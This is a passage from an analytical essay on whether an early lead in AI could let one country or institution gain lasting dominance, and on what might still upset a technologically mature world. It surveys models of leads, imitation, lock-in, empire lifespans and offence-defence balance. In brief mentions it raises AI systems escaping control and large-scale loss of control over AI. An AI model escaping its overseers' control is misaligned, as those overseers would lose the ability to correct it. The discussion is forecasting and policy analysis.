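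Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion assumes that the coalition is dominant before the threatening technology arrives. It also assumes that AI systems are roughly as capable as humans, and that people know how to make them reliably loyal. The coalition must also stay united and keep the same goals. MacAskill notes that even a global dictator might decide to give up power.

They also have doubts, chiefly about cybersecurity. A million copies of one AI system share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds one flaw might be able to take over the whole army, whereas an enemy can't quickly bribe a million human soldiers who all think differently. The institution could reduce this risk by using several different designs. If each of five designs had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw coming to light in a given year, and the flaws were independent, the chance of losing the entire force that year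 would be one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least a fifth of it would be almost 5 per cent. Designs from the same laboratory would probably share some flaws, which would make losing the entire force more likely.

Their other main doubt is about a rival whose AI outperforms the institution's. An institution that insists on loyalty might have to avoid the most capable designs because it can't check that they are loyal, while a less careful rival could use them. If this caution made the institution's machines a tenth as effective, an institution with 99 per cent of the world's computing power would still be almost ten times as strong as its rivals combined. If it had only 60 per cent, its rivals would be nearly seven times as strong as it was.

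In some contests, numbers may not make up for quality at all. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would lose to a good chess program, and adding another thousand wouldn't help. If defending a computer network is more like chess than like artillery, the table is too reassuring.

### What a six-month lead is worth

No institution is dominant now, so the argument depends on one becoming dominant. The usual candidate is whichever country or company is ahead in AI when progress becomes very fast. MacAskill expects that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage during an intelligence explosion.

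If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as capable as the follower. When capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable. When it doubles every three months, the same lead makes the leader 4 times as capable. Faster progress therefore increases the leader's relative advantage even if the follower is no further behind in time.

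The leader's advantage shrinks as both sides approach the same ceiling. Suppose capability doubles every three months at first and then levels off along a standard S-shaped curve, with the follower always six months behind.

| Follower's capability, as a share of the ceiling | Leader's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |
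| 90% | 97% | 1.08 times |
| 99% | 99.7% | 1.01 times |

The follower takes a little over three years to get from the top row to the bottom one. For about the first 17 months, the leader is at least twice as capable as the follower. The leader has to use its advantage during this period, because at technological maturity the follower has everything the leader has.

Leaders don't always use such a period. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use those four years to stop the Soviet programme, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because its leaders did not want to start another war. Soviet spies in the American project helped to shorten the lead.

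### Turning a lead into resources

A leader can keep its advantage by turning better technology into factories, territory or control over other people. Suppose the best robot factories can double a country's industry every year, and the leader builds them six months before the follower. Once both have them, both grow at the same rate, but the leader's half-year head start keeps its industry about 1.4 times as large, even though its technology is no longer better. If industry doubled every month instead, the leader's would stay 64 times as large.

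This lead would last until one side ran out of room. If both could only build on their own territory, the leader would fill its land first and the follower would catch up a few months later. To stay ahead, the leader would need to have taken something by then that the follower also needed.

The most obvious resources for a leader to seize are in space. The researcher Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he describes as speculative, that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy hits the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. If it couldn't, he thinks seizing resources in space might make existing dominance permanent but would not create it.

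Davidson's other route to dominance is accelerating economic growth. Large and small economies have long grown at similar rates, which keeps their relative sizes about the same. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Larger economies could then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and k sets the pace.

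Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while a rival with 40 per cent grows at 2 per cent, and each bloc's growth rate then rises in proportion to its output. The larger bloc is 1.5 times as big as its rival at the start, 2.25 times after 20 years, 6 times after 30 and about 50 times after 33. The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output in the following year, so it must fail before then. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

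Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

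A bloc like that might later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to their partners. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first group. He thinks a shared ideology or binding promises enforced by AI could prevent the split, and that a single country's government could forbid it. His answer for blocs is less convincing, since members would have to agree on how to enforce the promises before they knew which of them would be strongest.

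In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues much more confidently that the leaders would pull ahead. He thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year and that, within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would dwarf everyone else's. Robot factories would produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. His arithmetic is sound, since a country that grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years would end up about ten times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 3 per cent. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there would be. His conclusion also assumes that the follower would keep growing at 3 per cent even though it could see its rival's methods.

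### RAND's model of a lasting advantage

Whether a follower catches up depends on whether its gains from copying outweigh the leader's gains from being ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, models this contest between two economies. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can do will restore the balance in time.

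The model includes gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware available to run it. When investment responds slowly, the model also includes a gap in ordinary capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge shrink the gaps towards zero.

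If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, the quality gap x and the usage gap z change each year by

λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz and ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z

The constants λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are normally negative and measure how quickly each gap closes by itself. At −0.14, half the gap would disappear in about five years. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI more, and ρ is the extent to which better AI leads to wider use. The gaps close only if λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> is below zero and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is larger than βρ.

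One of Sytsma's illustrations sets both λs at −0.2 and both β and ρ at 0.9. If the two gaps start at 0.1, imitation takes 0.02 off the quality gap in a year, but learning adds 0.09, so the gap widens by about 0.07. The same happens to the usage gap. The leader pulls away even though knowledge leaks quickly to the follower and AI does not directly improve itself.

A shortage of chips or data centres limits how fast the leader can use its AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up. Under such a shortage, the gaps widen if βμ is larger than λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ), where μ is how strongly higher income leads to more hardware and λ<sub>h</sub> is how quickly the hardware gap closes. In the illustration above, βμ is 0.09 and the other side is 0.02, so the leader still pulls away. In an example with weaker learning and reinvestment, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, the values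 are 0.010 and 0.015, and the lead lasts for years but doesn't keep widening.

If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better AI helps its owner produce still better AI faster than rivals can copy it. This is an intelligence explosion largely confined to one country, and nothing in the model is strong enough to close the gap.

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. The length of the head start, which varied from 3 to 24 months, hardly changed how often the gaps closed, and mostly affected how large they became when they didn't.

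Sytsma says these shares are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on one range. He drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five runs in eight. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps, while only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others reached one. The upper limit of 0.50 combines estimates of how much automated research could speed up software with Sytsma's own assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed. If rivals would copy nearly everything, runaway leads should be far less common.

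The model also has no ceiling on technology. Sytsma mentions in a footnote that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, most runaway leads would end in a very large but finite gap. Technological maturity would close the quality gap completely, but the gap in hardware and income could remain. If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's and it spent a tenth of that on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. The leader would then own almost all the machines, even though the follower's were equally good.

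Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures he tried, which restricted the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and new infrastructure, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 per cent of the runs with one. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions without powerful allies. The model leaves out alliances, war and AI systems that escape control.

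### Why AGI might not turn into power

Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can do any human job and that organizations can deploy it reliably. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that if the United States or China had AGI, or soon would, this would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might sometimes not work.

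A government with an AI that plans naval campaigns better than any admiral would still need officers willing to trust its plans, and ships and crews or robots to carry them out. If its shipyards took eight years to build a fleet, a six-month lead in planning would end long before the fleet was ready.

Stokes proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
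- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over AI systems
- political effects that follow from the others, at home and abroad

The first state to build AGI would also face disadvantages. It would be the first that could lose control of AGI, and the first whose society would have to adapt to it. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare programmes to cushion the effects on its society.

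He also divides the contest into four phases: neither state has AGI but both are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it, and a leader might then not recognize a brief advantage in time to use it. In the six-month example, the leader is at least twice as capable for about 17 months, so spending a year arguing about whether it is really ahead would use up most of that time.

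Stokes also expects the follower to act, and advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China has it first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. Chinese planners can presumably draw the same conclusions. A leader has to survive whatever its rivals do when they believe they are about to fall permanently behind.

CNAS presents the analysis as informed speculation based on current rivalry and past experience, and does not measure how often technical leads have turned into power. The argument is strongest for the first few years, when AI still depends on human organizations and existing equipment. It would be weaker once AI systems could run factories and build whatever they needed, because robots would eventually do most of the slow steps.

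### Leaks, imitation and copied models

Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century, partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Davidson considers this the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. He concludes that the leading AI country probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

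AI may be unusually easy to copy. If a company sells access to its model online, foreign developers can collect the model's answers and train their own systems on them. Sometimes a hint is enough to help them copy a model. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that performance improved when the model did more computation before answering, and Davidson thinks the graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

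A follower that stole the file containing the leader's trained model would not need to reproduce the model. A file of a trillion bytes takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. The follower would still need chips to run the model, so restrictions on chips could matter more than secrecy. With a hundredth of the leader's computing power, it would have one AI worker for every hundred the leader had.

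Buyers can also take apart physical products, such as robots, to learn their designs. Davidson adds that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, which would then build the new robots in their own factories. A government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose money and customers might turn to China.

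A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, objects that leaks and spying happen at ordinary human speed. If China were progressing 100 times faster than normal, its ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster, so a one-year delay before a secret leaked would be worth a hundred years of normal progress.

The objection is strong where people do the leaking, as when an engineer changes jobs or a spy photographs a blueprint. It is weaker for copying that software can do, and a follower would have its own AI systems to study stolen designs. Imitation would probably speed up during an intelligence explosion, though nobody knows whether it would keep up with invention.

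Early printers kept their method of casting type secret, and its spread shows that even a small leak can give a technique away. It spread slowly enough to give some cities a head start of decades. A leader in AI would be better placed than the printers of Mainz only if it could get what it needed before its own secret got out.

Leaks are less of a threat to a leader that has already used its technological lead to gain control of resources or rivals. Even perfect copies of every design would not help a country that had no spare land or energy to build them. Leaks would also come too late to help a dominant institution's enemies if its police already controlled their laboratories. Diffusion therefore matters most early on, before anyone is secure.

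### Inventions that hurt their inventor

A leader can lose its place through its own inventions. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten large guns and turbine engines that outclassed every earlier battleship. This shortened the useful life of Britain's existing battleships, which were by far the largest fleet of the older type. Britain had a short lead in the new type, but Germany could now compete from a much more equal start, and an expensive naval race followed. Britain would have lost part of its advantage anyway, because other navies were already planning ships with only large guns.

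AI could threaten a leader's position more often, because rapid invention would repeatedly make existing forces obsolete. A country that had just spent a tenth of its income on a fleet of drones might invent a cheap way to disable them, and then have to assume that others would find it too. Keeping the method secret would work only until someone else discovered or stole it.

New inventions can also change who controls the leading country. Davidson suggests that a small group could stage a coup by using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The country would keep its lead, but the people who built that lead would lose control of it. The leading country's population might also be the first to encounter a persuasive new ideology or easily available biological weapons, which are another of MacAskill's examples.

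Dangers like these give leaders a reason to tighten their control. MacAskill expects those in power to want measures such as widespread surveillance, which would help guard against catastrophe and also keep them in office. A government might introduce surveillance for five years to stop terrorists from making a virus, and by the end find that it also works very well against the government's opponents.

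### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues that a regime can use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. In that time they develop the means to stay for another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity. A regime could therefore pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in.

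A regime may also entrench more over time, at first securing only its own position and later fixing particular laws. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to be an example, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' ideas. The US Constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, but a fair test of the idea must also include France's constitution of 1791. It lasted about a year, although its drafters also hoped to fix the principles of government for good.

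Each step has to be very reliable, because the risks compound. If the first step lasts 10 years and each later step lasts twice as long as the one before, 17 steps cover more than a million years. A regime that has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step has a 17 per cent chance of getting that far. At 99 per cent, it has an 84 per cent chance. If the chance of failure per step stays fixed, however small, the regime eventually falls, so to last indefinitely it has to keep cutting the risk. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each step, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

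Keeping the risk per step fixed is already a considerable achievement, because each step is longer than the last. A regime with a constant 1 per cent risk of falling each year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first ten years, 82 per cent for the next twenty and 67 per cent for the forty after that. If its annual risk never declines, it will almost certainly fall eventually.

The early steps are also the hardest, because they fall in the years with the most upsets. The earlier example had twenty undiscovered destabilizing inventions, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery in any year. Suppose each also has a 5 per cent chance of bringing down whoever is in power when it appears.

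| Step | Length | Expected destabilizing inventions | Regime's chance of surviving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 13 | 52% |
| 2 | 20 years | 6 | 73% |
| 3 | 40 years | 0.8 | 96% |
| 4 | 80 years | 0.01 | over 99.9% |

In this example, a regime that took power at the start would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving all four steps, and nearly all of the danger would be in the first thirty years. A regime that took power ten years later would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving the remaining inventions, and one that took power after thirty years would have a 96 per cent chance. The first leader therefore has worse odds than a regime in power once inventions become less frequent.

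The first leader can improve its odds by becoming harder to overthrow. If loyal AI cut the chance that each invention topples it from 5 to 1 per cent, its chance of surviving twenty inventions would rise from 36 to 82 per cent. It might also slow its own research or that of others. An early leader secures its place only if its defences improve faster than new threats arrive, and how fast they would improve is the least certain part of the estimate.

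Inventions might also never become rare enough for a regime to last. If designs kept improving by random draws, records (designs better than any before) would become rarer but never stop. If every record also brought down the government, a regime in power in year 10 would have only a one in 100,000 chance of still being in power in year one million. A dominant institution would do much better, because it would own most of the laboratories and make most of the records itself.

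When a regime falls, another usually takes its place and tries to secure its own position in the same way. It could therefore take decades to learn which regime will last, even if it was clear early on that one eventually would. In the example with twenty inventions, observers could be fairly confident that the regime in power would last only after about thirty years, when almost all the inventions had been discovered. With a much stronger leader, they could be fairly confident within the first few years, when most of the inventions were still to come.

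## What could still upset a world with nothing left to invent?

For most of history, technology changed too slowly for people to notice, but governments still fell. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner on the first kingdoms, whose papyri and clay tablets record hopes of triumph and fears of ruin but no expectation that material conditions would change. A pharaoh had far more reason to worry about rivals, droughts and invaders than about new machines. If upheaval was common when there was hardly any invention, it could stay common when there is none.

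This is the most serious objection to the fourth step of the argument, that no other cause of upheaval is strong enough to keep the future open. How strong the objection is depends on how unstable the slow-changing societies of the past were, which several researchers have tried to measure from how long empires and states lasted.

### How long empires and states lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, in which the share lasting at least *t* years is e<sup>−t/220</sup>. By that formula, about 26 of the 41 should have lasted at least a century and about four at least five centuries. The actual numbers were 27 and four, according to the list of lifespans in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

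On Arbesman's figures, the lifespans of empires follow an exponential distribution, so an empire had roughly a 1 in 220 chance of ending in any given year, whether it was ten years old or five hundred.

If slow invention protected empires, the earliest ones should have lasted longest. Discover reports only a weak tendency in that direction, a correlation of −0.23 between an empire's date and its duration. The twelve empires on the list that matured before 1000 BCE lasted about 290 years on average, and the 29 later ones about 180. But more than half of that gap comes from Elam, in what is now Iran, which is listed as lasting 1,000 years.

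Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, almost exactly the median of an exponential distribution with the same mean. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the data and that distribution (p = 0.71). However, Ciliberti estimated the distribution's mean from the same data he used to test it, which makes the test more lenient, and he notes that a high p-value doesn't prove the distribution is right.

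*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that a state's risk of ending depends on its age. It applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate the risk of death at each age, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's foundation and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), this pattern appeared in two separate databases, one of 324 states and one of 291. A human's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

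The studies agree that states did not become safer as they aged. A regime can reach lock-in escape velocity only if its risk of falling keeps declining, and there is no sign that this was normal in the past. At Ciliberti's average risk of 1 in 298 a year, an empire has about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, nearly 5,000 times lower.

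However, these figures count regimes, and a change of regime can leave much in place. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes his database of more than 440 states, which he and his co-authors used for the ageing study. He warns that an end date may mark the collapse of a whole society or merely a new dynasty, and he hopes to separate the two in future versions. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire but count each Chinese dynasty separately. China's rulers chose officials by examination in the Confucian classics, with interruptions, from around 600 until 1905, and several dynasties fell in that time. Someone who cared more about which values prevailed than which family ruled would find imperial China much more stable than its dynasties' lifespans suggest.

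### Why old regimes fell

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may lose resilience through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, or institutions that let elites extract wealth from everyone else, none of which requires an invention. A reader of Hanson's Overcoming Bias review similarly argued that companies decay as founders leave and trade secrets leak.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, put one such cause into an equation. An empire's territory *x* changes each year by

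rx(1 − e<sup>αt</sup>)

where *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak, and is negative before it. The constant *r* is the rate at which the empire would expand if it had no burdens, and *α* is how fast the cost of administering and coordinating it grows. Before the peak, that cost is smaller than the gains from expansion. Afterwards it is larger, and the empire shrinks. For Britain, the best fit has the burden growing by 7 per cent a year. Roman and colleagues compare this with the Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 per cent a year.

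The curve fits 14 empires, but all 14 had already risen and fallen, and a rise-and-fall curve with three adjustable parameters will fit most such histories. Roman and colleagues also smoothed away some sudden losses that they thought were artefacts of how historians recorded dates, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, when Brazil became independent. Nazi Germany also fits the curve, although it fell because other countries defeated it. The study shows that empires tend to rise and fall along similar curves, but it doesn't show that bureaucracy caused their fall.

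Rulers lost power for reasons that had little to do with technology or old age. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) covers the reigns of 175 Roman emperors, most of whom were assassinated, killed themselves or died in battle. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood and two colleagues, covers Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half of their reigns ended within ten years, and a long-reigning emperor was no more likely to lose the throne in the next year than a new one. Emperors came to the throne at very different ages, which could hide some effect of aging. But the pattern held for more than two thousand years, while the Chinese invented paper, gunpowder and printing. This suggests that invention made little difference to how often the throne changed hands.

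### What a mature world could do

The reply to the objection is that a mature civilization would resemble an ancient kingdom only in its lack of invention. Egypt under the pharaohs had very limited technology that changed slowly, while a mature civilization would have unchanging technology that covered nearly everything physics allows, including the tools its rulers would need to stay in power.

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He could then live indefinitely and make copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered.

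Rulers who never aged could still be overthrown by their own guards, so ending aging would not be enough to keep a regime stable. In 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered Pertinax and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, who ruled for about nine weeks.

Copies of a dictator might not make loyal guards. A thousand exact copies of Stalin would agree if he only wanted the Soviet Union to follow certain policies, but if he wanted to be in charge himself, each copy would want that for itself and they would become rivals. Copying a dictator's goals exactly therefore stabilizes a regime only when the goals don't depend on who holds them. An AGI with the goal of enforcing a written constitution would be a safer choice than an imitation of an ambitious man.

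Rulers at technological maturity could also choose what their subjects want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems that somebody designed, and thinks people may be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator whose citizens sincerely supported him would not need to spy on them. People could also alter their own minds. A religious believer might remove his capacity for doubt, and one who made himself want to obey a particular teacher could also make himself want to keep that preference.

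Accidents could still change an institution's values. Karnofsky cites notes by the physicist Jess Riedel on digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo any change. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of the AI that enforces its constitution, compares them once a year and resets any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, the majority goes wrong only if at least six are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 4 in ten billion a year, or about 0.04 per cent over a million years. Ancient dynasties had no comparable safeguard, since a son learned his father's principles once, imperfectly, and then taught his own version.

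Hanson points out that computer software is already immortal in this sense, but still "consistently rots". Programs usually rot because the machines and other programs around them change, so this kind of decay should mostly stop in a world without new machines. Error correction also preserves only what people have stored. If a constitution doesn't specify whether a colony may secede, somebody will still have to decide that, even after a million years of perfect copying.

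The end of invention is therefore not enough to guarantee stability. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. A technologically mature republic could ban the copying of minds, limit presidents to two terms and refuse to design its children's opinions, and its governments could go on changing for as long as it kept those rules. But a regime that did use these tools would no longer have to fear that new inventions would make them obsolete.

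### When attacking is easier than defending

A regime with perfect control at home can still lose a war. The risk depends partly on whether conditions are defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it, or offence-dominant, meaning the reverse. MacAskill notes that periods of defence-dominance have always ended, because someone found a way to overcome defences such as castles or trenches. At technological maturity there would be nothing new to find, so whichever condition held would probably continue.

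A mature world could be stuck with offence-dominance, where attacking is easier than defending. If two states had identical weapons and each could destroy the other's forces by striking first, each would have a reason to attack before the other did, even with nothing left to invent. If fear, miscalculation or a bad leader created a 0.5 per cent chance of war every year, the two would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding war for a thousand years.

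Long-run stability depends partly on whether attackers can seize what they attack or only destroy it. Suppose ten equal states share the world, and on average one conquers another every century. After about 900 years a single state remains, and the future may then be settled. If attacks only destroy, nobody wins, and survivors may rebuild and fight again. An offence-dominant world would remain unsettled for long only if conquests didn't last or if attackers gained nothing from them.

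The balance between offence and defence could also fall between the extremes. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and deterring them is cheap. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. The worst case is a moderate offensive advantage, where states need large forces to deter attack and the wars that do happen are large. At maturity, no new invention would shift the balance, so states could go on paying for those forces indefinitely.

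### Star systems

MacAskill thinks settling space could make defence-dominance permanent. If star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer, their first owners can keep them for as long as they like, so the rule for allocating them would have enormous consequences. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

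Distance helps a defender. A fleet that crosses ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light takes a century to arrive. The defenders can see the launch ten years after it happens, which leaves them 90 years to prepare using the entire output of their star.

But a projectile travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would make the same journey in about 10.1 years, giving the defenders about five weeks' warning. A one-kilogram object moving at that speed carries as much energy as roughly 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. MacAskill calculates that launching small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Such low energy needs would help attackers as much as settlers, so star systems may be easy to ruin even if they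 are hard to capture. However, dust in space would damage the projectiles, and defenders could scatter their industry across many small habitats, so it is hard to say which side would have the advantage.

### How the balance shifts with scale

The balance between attack and defence can shift when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They found that growing investment by both sides favours offence at first, then defence once investment is high enough, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

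This can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equal resources. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
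| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When both sides search very little for flaws, the attacker usually finds none, and when both search thoroughly, the attacker finds almost all of them but the defender has already repaired them.

Ground war can follow the same pattern. A slightly larger attacking force can go round an army that is too small to cover a border, but not once the defenders cover the entire line. In the autumn of 1914, the armies in France and Belgium extended their trenches until the line ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and the front then hardly moved for more than three years.

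This is encouraging for stability, since a mature civilization could produce far more of everything than anyone can today. It could also finish searching its software for flaws if it stopped rewriting it, whereas today every update can introduce new ones. But the two models cover only two kinds of conflict. During the Cold War, cities did not become easier to defend as both sides built more nuclear missiles. A world could have impregnable borders and computer networks and still be unable to defend against a single weapon of another kind.

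### Weapons that anyone could build

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept this secret for long, because others would have worked it out. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and watch everyone closely, and many cities would probably still have burned. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

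According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point obtain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, so that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

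A technologically mature civilization would have already made nearly every possible invention, including any that could destroy it, and survived, which is some reason for confidence. But it would still know how to make the weapons. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a danger and closing when someone discovers an affordable protection. If no such protection is possible, the world would remain permanently vulnerable, even at technological maturity.

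Protection would then depend on policing that never lapsed. Suppose ten billion people live in such a world, one in ten million of them would use the weapon if they could, and the police stop 99.9 per cent of those who try. That leaves about one successful attack in each generation, or more than thirty in a thousand years. To go a thousand years with only a 1 per cent chance of any attack, the police would have to cut their failure rate by a factor of more than 3,000, to less than one in three million attempts.

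A permanently vulnerable world is therefore unlikely to stay as it is. It could build an enforcement system strict enough to prevent the attacks, but the people running it would hold a great deal of power for as long as the danger lasted. If it failed to build one, a catastrophe could destroy much of its technology, and it would no longer be technologically mature. The survivors would have to rediscover what they had lost, and the upheavals that come with invention could start again.

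Repeated collapse and recovery could in principle go on for a very long time. Bostrom argues in his earlier paper that this would require a finely balanced cause of collapse, too strong for any advanced civilization to overcome but never strong enough to kill everyone. He expects that even after many millennia of this cycle, a civilization would eventually go extinct, become sustainable or turn into something no longer human.

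### Rival societies

Competition can change societies without a war. Karnofsky thinks it is the source of change most likely to continue after advanced technology arrives, but he gives reasons why it might end. One society might gain so large a lead that it takes over, the major powers might divide up the galaxy and bind themselves not to encroach on one another, or settlements in space might be easy to defend.

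MacAskill describes how such an agreement could work. Two countries would build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and each would examine the other's systems to confirm this. These inspections depend on people being able to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which they can't yet do reliably. If they could, a balance of power might last without either side having to trust the other's future leaders.

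In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson argues that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition among many evolving groups in a stable universe eventually makes the "fittest" values the most common.

Given enough time, a small growth advantage can change which values dominate a population. Suppose 1 per cent of a population holds values that make this group grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, perhaps because its members work longer hours or have more children. The group makes up half of the population after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920. With an advantage of only 0.01 per cent a year, reaching 99 per cent takes about 92,000 years, which is still short compared with the millions of years that lock-in is supposed to last.

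Hanson's process requires a stable universe because invention can change which values are fittest. A warrior code that suited mounted nobles became a handicap once infantry had good guns. If conditions keep changing, competition keeps favoring different values. At technological maturity, conditions could stay fixed long enough for selection to finish, so the end of invention would help the process along. Competition would cause a great deal of turmoil on the way, but it would eventually fix which values shape the future.

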